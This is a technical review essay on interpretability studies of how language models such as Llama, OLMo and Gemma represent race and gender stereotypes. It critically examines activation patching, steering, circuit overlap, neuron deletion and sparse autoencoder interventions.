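Here $m^{\ell}$ is the MLP output in the run they patched and $\tilde m^{\ell}$ is the output from the other run. The later layers keep their original outputs. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect. If patching an MLP layer in the normal way raised the relative logit by 0.15 and exchanging its contribution at the end raised it by 0.01, the remaining 0.14 would have passed through later layers. (Vig and colleagues use "direct" differently, for the part of a prompt's effect that bypasses the component.)

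Only MLP layers near the end of the network had a direct effect on the answer. MLP outputs at the persona word "Asian" can't have a direct effect, whichever layer they come from, because the model predicts the answer from the residual stream at the last position and an MLP layer writes only to its own position. The measurement adds only that early MLP outputs at the last position have no noticeable direct effect either. Both facts are compatible with the account, but they don't favour it over one in which attention carries the word itself.

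Of the 512 attention heads in the 1B model, eight had a strong positive effect on the correct answer and four had a strong negative one. Five of these twelve attended more to words about race than to other persona words. When Poonia and Jain replaced the MLP outputs for a persona based on race or colour with those for a word like "good", the heads that had focused on the persona word attended to it much less.

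An early MLP layer's output at a word can therefore help determine whether later heads pick up information from that word. Prakash and Lee tested derivation and copying in separate experiments, and this result connects the two. For most heads, however, only the first MLP layer mattered, so those heads may simply have been responding to a different word.

### Hedges and tag questions

*It's How You Ask* compares responses to prompts written in different styles. GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version was more direct. The other contained more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and other features that linguists have found more often in women's language. This second version tended to produce simpler and less formal responses.

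The study's patching experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities with and without a patch. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary and grows when words that are likely under $P$ are rare under $Q$. If one word has a probability of 90% under $P$ and 0.1% under $Q$, and all other words are treated as a single alternative, the divergence is about 5.9 using natural logarithms.

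The average divergence fell gradually, from about 6.5 in layers 0–7 to 5.4 in layer 22, where a patch still had 83% of the largest effect, so the effect is hardly localised. The decline is probably not due to chance. In the five layers with the highest averages, the standard deviation across the 1,034 pairs of prompts was 3.4 to 3.7, which implies a standard error of only about 0.11 if the pairs are independent. But those five averages lie between 6.40 and 6.57, too close together to single out any one layer.

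One would also expect a nearly flat curve if the patch replaced the whole residual stream. If it did so at every position, the later layers would compute what they compute on the other prompt, so the divergence would be the same whichever layer the researchers patched. The curve would then contain no information about where the model processes the phrasing.

The size of the divergence is suspicious too. Both versions are requests for the same document, so the next word wouldn't be expected to change as drastically as in the example above. The rewritten prompts also differ in length, so their positions don't line up, and the study doesn't explain how it matched them. Some of the effect may be general damage to the model. The divergence between the two unpatched prompts would be a useful baseline, but the study doesn't report it.

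Probes couldn't distinguish the two styles from the averaged embeddings (50% accuracy) but reached 96% after the first layer and 99% at layer 5. The 50% is hard to believe because an average of embeddings contains information about which words occur, and the hedged emails had nearly three times as many hedges as the direct ones. A simple classifier should be able to use that difference. Until someone explains why it couldn't, the jump in accuracy isn't good evidence that the first layer derives anything.

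### "Black" and "white" after alignment training

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3 70B before and after this alignment training, using 9,232 prompts about race. Explicit prompts ask whether the model agrees that, for example, "black" is related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". Implicit prompts ask it to assign "black" and "white" to the two objects, without stating an association.

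Alignment training lowered the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, however, it raised the share of answers that paired "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would indicate no bias. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned model made the equivalent pairings in only 38.5% of answers.

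They suggest that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so its learned safeguards against racial bias don't activate. A missing feature could therefore lead to more stereotyped output. Suppose an association adds 1 to the score of the stereotyped answer, and alignment training creates a response that subtracts 3 whenever the "race" feature is active. The net contribution is then −2 when the feature is active and 1 when it isn't.

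But a safeguard that fails to activate would only return the model to its level of bias before alignment training, so it doesn't explain why bias rose well above that level. One possible reason is that the original model often failed to follow the task and gave partly arbitrary answers, which would pull its score towards 50%. Its score of 49.6% on the explicit prompts fits this. Another possible reason is colour symbolism. The aligned model scored 93.6% even when the prompt told it to consider black and white "purely as colors", so some of the pairings may not come from associations with race.

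Sun and colleagues examined the internal activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activations at "black" and "white" and used them to replace those at the word "something" in a question asking whether that word refers to race or color. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. A positive score means the inserted activations favoured "color".

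| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", described as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Original, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" score almost the same in implicit prompts as in prompts that describe them as colours. Sun and colleagues conclude that the original model represents both meanings and that alignment training weakens the racial one. They report a 52.2% reduction in the introduction, but the results section doesn't show how they calculated it.

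The original model's scores are a problem for this conclusion because they are all close to zero, even for names, which ought to favour "race" clearly. The original model may represent both meanings, or it may be bad at answering the question. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because each model interprets its own activations. A second test, in which the models described their activations in words and the aligned model mentioned race 74.4% less often, has the same limitation.

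Exchanging activations between the original and aligned models would help show whether the representation itself had changed. If activations from the aligned model still favoured "color" inside the original model, it would have. *Represented but misread* (2026) made this kind of exchange between models before and after fine-tuning, on a task unrelated to race. From layer 14 upwards, the difference between the two versions lay at the positions after the text, and exchanging activations at the text itself had no effect. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model uses information without changing much about how the upper layers represent it.

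### Adding race back in

Sun and colleagues also tested their explanation by steering, which means altering activations to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They saved the activations at the words "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, this lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 12 to 39 percentage points.

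They repeated the test with ten neighbouring layers at a time. Steering layers 5 to 14 reduced the pairing of "black" with weapons from 90% to 70% and with negative words from 100% to 75%. Steering beyond layer 18 had little or no effect. Early activations at these words therefore influence the answer. But the weak effect of steering later layers doesn't show that early layers create the racial meaning, because attention may already have moved the information elsewhere by then. The experiment also replaced whole activations, so it doesn't separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention.

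It is also unclear whether the steering activated a safeguard. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so the smaller model seems to have little protection even when race is easy to recognise. Inserting activations from another sentence might instead have disrupted the pairing task and moved the answers towards 50%. A control that inserts activations from "Color: black and white" could test this. If the bias stayed the same, the racial meaning would be a much more likely cause of the original reduction.

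Fine-tuning the model to treat the two words as racial terms had a larger effect, reducing the share to about 42%. The training changed weights in attention layers but not in MLP layers. Training only layers 21 to 32 still lowered the share to 58.7%, so researchers can also change this behaviour by modifying later layers.

### Patient gender in layer 18

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. The model had learned real differences in how often each sex has a disease, but it exaggerated them. It made 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with about 76% in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it made 98% of patients female, compared with 64% in the United States.

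To find where gender could be changed, the researchers took the MLP output at "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it into the disease prompt, one layer and position at a time. They scored each patch as

$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the patch and $p_*$ the probability after it. A patch that raises the probability from 6% to 53% scores 0.5. Averaged over six diseases, the most effective place was the MLP layer numbered 18, at the last token of the disease name. The published map starts at layer 1 and leaves out layer 0, the first in the network.

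When the researchers generated full descriptions, the patch did not change the patient's gender at its normal strength. When they multiplied the inserted activation by two or more, every patient with either disease became male. A doubled activation may be stronger than anything the model would normally produce at that position, so this result shows that layer 18 is a good place to control gender, but not that it normally determines gender. The failure at normal strength is consistent with other layers having already written "female" into the residual stream too strongly for a single MLP output to outweigh.

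The patch worked without scaling for at least one disease, colon cancer, for which OLMo usually describes male patients. When Ahsan and colleagues patched in the unscaled layer 18 output for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%.

This fits poorly with Prakash and Lee's account, in which attention copies gender away from the word mostly in lower and middle layers. An MLP output in layer 18 can reach later positions only through attention heads in layer 19 or above, so those heads must still be carrying gender information from the disease name. This is closer to Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which attention extracts attributes in middle and upper layers.

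Early MLP layers may still be where the model first derives "female" from "multiple sclerosis", with layer 18 then strengthening the feature or changing its form. Inserting gender at layer 18 doesn't test this. Prakash and Lee replaced five early layers together, while Ahsan and colleagues' map shows one layer at a time, so a weak effect in each early layer wouldn't contradict Prakash and Lee's result. Copying the activations of layers 1 to 5 together from a preeclampsia prompt into a colon cancer prompt would be a closer comparison.

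OLMo described 74% of patients with hepatitis B as Asian and 69% of those with sarcoidosis as Black. Patching affected race most in layer 4 and layers 18 to 20, but even scaled patches changed the patient's race less reliably than gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out. Layer 4 lies within the range that Prakash and Lee patched, so the race results in OLMo, unlike the gender results, give some support for an early site.

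*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares the distances between Mistral-7B's representations of demographic groups with differences in the groups' answers to real surveys. The match was weakest in the first quarter of the layers, and for combinations of race and religion it kept improving into the last quarter. This seems to contradict the early-layer account, but Robbani measured the representations at the final token of the prompt, where information about the group can arrive only through attention. Early MLP layers could still have processed that information at the word naming the group.

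Of Ahsan and colleagues' experiments, the one on occupations is the most relevant to stereotyped completions. They copied the layer 18 output for "prostate" into Vig and colleagues' profession prompts, using 46 sentences in which OLMo had produced a female pronoun. They used twenty of the sentences to choose a scaling factor of 5 and tested it on the other 26, where the patch changed the gender in all but one. For example, in a sentence about why a nurse was fired, "she repeatedly failed to follow" became "he repeatedly failed to follow".

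None of the published examples turns into a text about prostate cancer. This is better evidence for a separable gender feature than Prakash and Lee's patches from "nanny", because "prostate" has little in common with a male worker except gender. But the fivefold scaling makes it uncertain whether the model uses this feature in the same way without intervention. And "prostate" is linked to men by anatomy, so the patch doesn't show that the model derives the same feature from a word like "pilot".

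## Whether stereotyped gender is separate from factual gender

Many language models give "she" a higher probability than "he" after both "The nurse said that" and "The sister said that", although only "sister" has factual gender. A model could derive a single "female" feature from both words, or it could have a separate feature for each kind of gender. It could also derive gender in two different ways and then use the same later components to turn it into "she". If there is only one feature, removing it to prevent stereotypes would also make the model worse at choosing pronouns for words like "sister".

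Two recent studies reach opposite conclusions. Veloso and Schütze (2026) report in *GKnow* that stereotyped and factual gender are severely entangled. Shan and Mueller switched off individual features in Gemma-2-9B and concluded that stereotypes rely on mechanisms independent of those that recognize gender and race. The studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions, and neither study isolates the step in which a model derives gender from an occupation.

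### Shared directions for pronouns and occupations

Earlier work had already pointed towards a shared feature. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, calculated which direction in a component's input affects a chosen difference between logits. Let $y$ be the vector of all logits, and let $n$ be a vector with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other word. Then $n^{\mathsf T}y$ is the logit difference between the two pronouns. If a component turns its input $x$ into logits through a matrix $W$, then

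$$n^{\mathsf T}Wx = (W^{\mathsf T}n)^{\mathsf T}x$$

The vector $W^{\mathsf T}n$ is therefore the input direction that the component converts into a preference for "she". Attention heads have this linear form if we treat their attention weights as fixed, so the calculation needs almost no data. For MLP layers, Dunefsky and Cohan use a linear approximation, much as attribution patching does.

They calculated one direction for predicting a pronoun from a name and another for predicting an occupation from a name. If an input scores $k$ on the first direction $v_1$, its average score on the second direction $v_2$ is

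$$k\,\frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2}$$

assuming that the input is otherwise random. For example, if both directions have length 1 and $v_1 \cdot v_2$ is 0.8, an input that scores 2 on the pronoun direction will score 1.6 on average on the occupation direction. Dunefsky and Cohan found that the model uses the same features for both tasks. The gender of a name therefore helps to determine which occupation the model predicts. But this stereotype runs from a name to an occupation, so it doesn't show whether "nurse" activates the same direction.

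### The GKnow prompts

Veloso and Schütze built a set of prompts that varies two things, the word that suggests a gender and the word that the model has to predict. These are some of the combinations:

| Word that suggests a gender | Predict a pronoun | Predict a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
| Factually gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
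| Stereotyped noun | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

The full grid of 20 combinations also includes pronouns and explicit gender words such as "woman" as clues, and names and nouns as predictions. The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" in "the nurturing person". Veloso and Schütze tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B on 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts. They focused on predictions of pronouns and genders because the models gave the expected names and nouns probabilities well below 1%.

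Some of the gender prompts are a doubtful test of stereotyping. The experiments mostly use questions, such as what gender nurses "are associated with", to which "female" is a correct answer. A model can know that most nurses are women without assuming that a particular nurse is a woman, so the pronoun prompts are the better test.

### Edge attribution patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that by itself reproduces most of a given behaviour. To find circuits, Veloso and Schütze used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge connects the output of one component, $u$, to the input of a later one, $v$. Its score is

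$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them, and $L$ measures performance on the task. The first factor is how much the output of $u$ differs between the prompts. The rest is how strongly a change in the input of $v$ affects $L$.

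With $m = 5$, the method calculates this response at five points, starting one fifth of the way from the counterfactual embeddings to the original ones and ending at the original ones. Averaging helps when the response is flat at one end. If the five gradients were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, using only the gradient at the original prompt would give the edge a score of zero, whereas the average gradient is 0.46.

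Veloso and Schütze then kept the 10,000 highest-scoring edges, then the top 20,000, and so on, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the counterfactual prompt. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of all edges in these models, and one of 100,000 contains less than 7%.

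### How much the circuits have in common

The researchers compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of edges (or components) found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of behaviour that remains when a circuit from one task is used to perform another. The table compares the circuits for nouns like "sister" with those for words like "nurse".

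| Model and prediction | Component overlap | Edge overlap | "Nurse" circuit on "sister" task | "Sister" circuit on "nurse" task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronoun | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Llama, gender | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| OLMo, pronoun | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| OLMo, gender | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

An edge overlap of about 0.4 is far above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 7% of the edges would have an overlap of about 0.04. But some of the overlap may be unrelated to gender, because any task that ends in predicting a word may need some of the same edges. Comparing both circuits with one for an unrelated task would show how many edges they share for this reason.

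In Llama, the stereotype circuit for predicting a gender reached a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts like "She identifies as", higher than the 0.91 of the circuit found on those prompts. This is possible because faithfulness measures only whether the expected behaviour occurs, as Veloso and Schütze point out. The two circuits share only 8% of their edges.

Circuit size may explain that combination. If a circuit of 10,000 edges lay entirely inside one of 125,000, the overlap would also be 8%, and the large circuit could do everything the small one does. Something close to this may have happened, since the stereotype circuit only just reached the 80% threshold on its own task, which suggests that it needed many edges. The other circuit passed the threshold easily. A large circuit's ability to perform a simpler task is therefore weak evidence that stereotyped and factual gender are entangled.

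In Llama, factual circuits recovered only 42% to 75% of the behaviour on stereotype tasks, while stereotype circuits recovered 83% to 100% on factual tasks with the same type of prediction. Llama therefore seems to need additional connections to get from "nurse" to "she", which could be the ones that derive gender from the occupation. In OLMo, the difference was small for pronouns, where factual circuits recovered 84% to 91% of the behaviour on stereotype tasks.

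The counterfactual prompts probably made the circuits look more alike. For both "nurse" and "sister", Veloso and Schütze replaced the subject with "male" or, if the number of tokens didn't match, another factually gendered word. Both circuits therefore have to include the components that process factually male words. Vig and colleagues introduced the same problem by replacing "nurse" with "man". Using "pilot" as the counterfactual for "nurse" would have kept factual gender out of the stereotype task.

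Even identical circuits wouldn't prove that the model uses a single feature for factual and stereotyped gender, because the same attention head could transmit "female" for a sister and "nurse" for a nurse.

### Deleting 50 neurons

In their other main experiment, Veloso and Schütze estimated how much each neuron, an individual hidden unit of an MLP layer, contributed to gender predictions from stereotyped words. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and averaged the gradients along the way. They then set the ten or fifty neurons with the largest contributions to zero, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands in the model.

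| | Llama, intact | Llama, 50 deleted | OLMo, intact | OLMo, 50 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, stereotype prompts | 78.8% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| Expected answer, factual prompts | 100% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Male–female gap, stereotype prompts | 21.8 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 11.0 |
| Male–female gap, factual prompts | 43.8 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 23.4 |

The gap is the difference between the probabilities of the male and female answers, in percentage points. Deleting the neurons shrank it by 66% on stereotype prompts and 59% on factual ones in Llama, and by 36% and 42% in OLMo. One would expect such similar proportions if the neurons amplify a single gender signal that is stronger for "sister" than for "nurse". Deleting 50 random neurons in Llama had no significant effect, so the reductions there aren't due to general damage from losing 50 neurons.

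Veloso and Schütze also deleted 50 neurons in Llama that ranked highly for stereotype prompts but not for factual ones, and no final answer changed. This supports their view that no separate set of stereotype neurons exists, but the test is somewhat unfair because they didn't delete any of the neurons that both tasks use, which include many of the most influential ones.

The deletion also removed some of the model's ability to choose "she" for a sister. A benchmark that covers only stereotypes would not have measured this loss, and the large drop in stereotyped answers would have made the deletion look like a success.

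However, many of the deleted neurons may have more to do with the kind of word the model has to produce than with whether the gender clue is factual or stereotyped. When Llama predicted pronouns, 70 of the 100 most important neurons for stereotyped words like "nurse" were also among the top 100 for factually gendered words like "sister". Only 9 of those 100 were also important for predicting "female" or "male" from stereotyped words.

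The examples that Veloso and Schütze publish support the same conclusion. One is a neuron in OLMo's last layer that lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman", and all ten are in layer 23 or above of 32. They chose examples by their direct effect on the vocabulary, which favours late layers. Deleting a neuron that raises the score of "she" will reduce the probability of "she" after both "nurse" and "sister", even if the model derives the stereotyped gender of "nurse" and the factual gender of "sister" separately.

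Some of the neurons may not be about gender. On pronoun prompts with stereotyped words, deleting five neurons in OLMo reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, counted across prompts. The number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. In Llama, deleting 50 neurons raised the share of neutral answers to stereotype prompts, such as "they" and "person", from 0% to 30%, while opposite-gender answers fell from 21.3% to 17.5%.

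### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

Whole components and neurons often take part in several functions at once. Sparse autoencoders try to avoid this problem by rewriting an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the learned direction for one feature, $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has many more directions than $x$ has coordinates, but training forces most $f_j$ to be zero on any given input. To delete a feature, researchers set its $f_j$ to zero and leave the others unchanged. The features are estimates, and the reconstruction leaves out some of what the model represents.

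In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used such features as the nodes of a circuit, in place of attention heads and MLP layers. They applied the method to a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. After they removed the features that a human judged irrelevant to the profession, many of them about gender, the classifier relied much more on the profession.

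So the model's representations of gender and profession were at least partly separable. But biographies contain names and pronouns, which the classifier could use to determine gender. The experiment doesn't show whether a model represents the gender it associates with "nurse" separately from the gender of "she".

### Names and professions in Gemma

Shan and Mueller gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to label each one. For some lists, it had to label names or professions as male or female. For others, it had to choose one of four racial groups, or the level of education that a profession requires. Recognising gender from a name counts as legitimate knowledge here, while assigning a gender to "engineer" counts as a stereotype.

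They chose which features to remove in two ways:

- Attribution estimates how much a feature $f$ contributes to the answer $y$, measured as $\log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(f = 0))$. It favours features that affect what the model writes.
- Correlation compares a feature's activation with a demographic label across many examples. It favours features that are active when, for instance, a name is female, whether or not the model uses them.

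Shan and Mueller removed the top 100 features in each layer. They measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's labels for a profession and an even split between the groups. For education, they compared the labels with US employment statistics.

| Features removed | Effect on profession bias | Name recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from names, by attribution | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender from professions, by attribution | −3.5% | 87.3% → 87.3% |
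| Race from names, by attribution | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race from professions, by attribution | −23.1% | 94.9% → 94.3% |
| Race from professions, by correlation | +11.1% | 94.9% → 81.1% |

For race, removing features chosen by attribution reduced the stereotype considerably with little loss of recognition. The last row shows that not every method of choosing features achieved this.

The gender result is much weaker than it looks in the table. Nearly all professions had exactly the same score before and after the best gender intervention. Shan and Mueller name cook (−0.59), CEO (−0.54) and supervisor (−0.54) as the improvements. Averaged over all 41 professions, these three changes come to −0.041, which is practically the whole 0.042 drop in the average score, from 0.686 to 0.644.

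Each profession appeared eight times in the pool of prompts. If all eight labels are the same, their divergence from an even split is 1 bit, and if seven are the same, it is 0.46 bits. One changed label therefore produces a difference of −0.54, exactly the value for "CEO" and "supervisor". The value for "cook" matches one changed label out of seven. The 6.1% reduction appears to come from three changed labels among more than 300, which is far too few to establish that stereotyped gender has its own mechanism.

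Shan and Mueller's test on Winogender, which asks a model to decide whom a pronoun refers to, is better evidence. In 240 of the benchmark's 720 examples, the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype of the occupation. Removing the attribution features for gender and profession raised accuracy on those 240 examples from 69.6% to 79.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, and nearly all of the improvement came from the examples that conflict with stereotypes, as one would expect if the model relied less on stereotypes.

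But the method for choosing features hardly mattered on this benchmark. The other three methods, including correlation, raised accuracy on the same examples to between 78.3% and 78.9%. Removing an equal number of random features would show whether the gain depends on features related to gender.

### What the removed features respond to

The features with the largest attributions don't look like representations of gender or race. The published examples respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax, and technical descriptions. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal or technical language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with certain groups.

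This explanation doesn't fit the prompts well. Each prompt is a list of words with the same instructions, so the formality of the text doesn't vary between "janitor" and "engineer". The features might instead help the model process lists and produce labels in a fixed format. Removing them made the outputs less regular in some cases. Removing the attribution features for gender and profession raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, by 70.5%. Removing those for race and names, which had reduced bias most, raised it by only 3.4%.

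Reversing the format, so that Gemma had to write the label before the word, also changed the results. Every intervention on race now increased racial bias and reduced name recognition. The interventions on gender still tended to reduce bias, but name recognition got worse. If the features contained a general stereotype that the model keeps separate from its knowledge of names, the order of the label and the word shouldn't matter this much.

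### Prior collapse

For education, removing features by attribution increased the divergence from employment statistics by 75.5%. Gemma had assigned teachers a bachelor's degree in 75% of cases and a master's in 25%, but afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, its answers shifted from 75% master's degrees to 86% bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", because the model falls back on a common answer when it loses the information that distinguishes one profession from another.

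Removing features by correlation reduced the divergence by 30.7%, but it made some individual answers less plausible. For example, the share of lawyers with doctoral degrees fell from 100% to 43%, with the rest split between bachelor's and master's degrees.

Similarly, a model that lost all gender information might write "he" after every occupation, as the LLaMA models tended to do for neutral words. The bias score for "nurse" could then improve or stay the same depending on how often the model defaulted to "he", and researchers couldn't tell from the score whether they had removed a stereotype or the model's general knowledge of gender. An even split between "he" and "she" wouldn't prove success either, since a model that answered at random would also produce one.

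### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Veloso and Schütze | Shan and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Up to 50 MLP neurons | 100 autoencoder features per layer |
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
| Test of stereotypes | Pronoun or gender after an occupation or trait | Labels for lists of professions |
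| Test of legitimate knowledge | Nouns like "sister", names, pronouns and gender words | Names only |
| Measure of damage | Answers and probabilities | Share of correct answers |

Much of the disagreement may come from how studies measure damage to factual gender. When Veloso and Schütze deleted only ten neurons in OLMo, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 77.5% to 65%, while the share of correct factual answers fell only from 98.9% to 97.3%. But the gap between male and female probabilities on factual prompts fell by about a quarter, from 40.0 to 30.3 points, a loss that counting answers alone would mostly miss.

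A single shared feature can produce this pattern. Suppose a "female" feature has a strength of 4 for "sister" and 1 for "nurse", and that without it the logit of "he" would be 0.6 higher than that of "she". The invented numbers below are the logit of "she" minus that of "he".

| Word (invented numbers) | Feature intact | Feature halved |
|---|---|---|
| sister | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| nurse | 0.4 | −0.1 |

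Halving the feature changes the pronoun for "nurse" but not for "sister", even though the model has only one mechanism for both. Shan and Mueller's finding that name recognition survived is therefore compatible with a shared feature. To rule out a shared feature, they would need to report the model's probabilities for names as well as its answers.

Veloso and Schütze's results would fit equally well if the model derived stereotyped and factual gender in two different ways, as long as both led to the same output neurons. The entanglement they found could be real but begin only after the model has derived "female" from "nurse" and from "sister".

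How entangled the two kinds of gender appear to be also depends on the model and on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. Shan and Mueller argue that setting a well-trained autoencoder's features to zero is like setting activations to their average. Veloso and Schütze tried setting their neurons to average values as well as to zero. Using averages for 50 neurons in Llama was fairly selective, reducing stereotyped answers from 78.8% to 68.8% and correct factual answers only from 100% to 98.9%. In OLMo, correct factual answers fell from 98.9% to 73.1%, a far larger loss than when the same number of neurons were set to zero.

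Researchers could compare stereotyped and factual gender directly by applying Shan and Mueller's interventions to the GKnow prompts in Gemma and measuring the logit difference after "nurse" and "sister". If the stereotype had its own features, removing them should shrink the difference for "nurse" and barely affect it for "sister". Repeating this in Llama is harder for now, because the autoencoders that Shan and Mueller tried there gave attribution scores too low to be reliable.

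### Whether "male" is itself the stereotype

According to Prakash and Lee, early MLP layers derive "male" from "doctor". If the model also uses this feature for "brother", then the feature is an ordinary representation of gender that the model also applies to a word that doesn't specify one. The stereotype would then be in the MLP parameters that write the feature when they receive "doctor" as input, rather than in the feature itself.

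Deleting the "male" feature would then be the wrong remedy, because it would also remove it from "brother" and "king". Weakening the link between "doctor" and "male" would affect only "doctor", if the parameters that create the link aren't also needed for other words. Some researchers have designed edits to the model's weights that are meant to reduce stereotyped gender without changing factual gender.

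Some evidence suggests that stereotyped and factual gender share a feature. Ahsan and colleagues' patch from "prostate" worked even in sentences about nurses, and Limisiewicz and colleagues found signs of both kinds of gender in the early MLP layers of LLaMA-7B. Neither finding is conclusive, because one layer can write two different directions and Ahsan and colleagues amplified their patch.

GKnow adds little about the early layers. Its circuits show which components interact, but the overlap scores don't show whether the shared edges are in the derivation step or near the output. The edges shared by all the gender tasks also differ between the models. In the middle layers, they mostly involve attention heads in Llama and connections between MLP layers in OLMo.

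To test whether the early layers use the same feature for factual and stereotyped gender, researchers could calculate a gender direction in the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5, using only words with factual gender, such as "brother" and "sister". They would then replace the value along that direction at "doctor" with the value from "nurse". If the feature is shared, the model's preference should shift from "he" towards "she", but it should still treat the person as a doctor. If this patch had no effect, but patching along a direction calculated from other stereotyped occupations did, the model would have a separate feature for stereotyped gender in those layers. Deleting that feature could then remove the stereotype without changing the pronoun for "brother".

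## The prompt "The princess lost her crown"

Patching whole layers can't show which part of a layer's output leads to the pronoun. Newer methods divide a model into thousands of smaller parts and trace a prediction through them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method to trace the prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown" back to individual pieces of the model's weight matrices. A princess is female by definition, so this example tests the method and isn't direct evidence about stereotypes. But it shows how a model can get from a noun to a gendered pronoun, in far more detail than the experiments on "doctor" and "nurse".

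### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the parts of a model that contributed to one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the parts that were active at each token position, and the predicted word. Each edge has a number that estimates how much one node contributed directly to another. Researchers usually calculate it by multiplying the activation of the source $s$ by the gradient of the target $t$:

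$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

If the source has an activation of 4 and each unit of it raises the target by 0.5, the edge has a weight of 2. Attribution patching uses the same linear estimate, but it compares the source's activation with its value on another prompt instead of with zero. To count only direct effects, researchers stop the gradient from flowing through any other node. Otherwise, the weight of an edge from an early node would also include that node's effects through later nodes.

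Even a short prompt activates hundreds of parts, so researchers prune the graph, removing nodes and edges that contribute little to the prediction. They can then start at the output word and follow the largest edges backwards. Unlike Prakash and Lee's feature map, which starts from a guess, an attribution graph lets researchers find the nodes first and label them afterwards by looking at other texts that activate them.

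### Transcoders

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with graphs whose nodes come from transcoders instead of whole layers and attention heads. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that receives the input of an MLP layer, $h$, and predicts the layer's output, $\hat m$, using a large set of features $z$, only a few of which are active at a time:

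$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A sparse autoencoder only describes what a layer represents, while a transcoder also approximates how an MLP layer computes its output from its input. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers.

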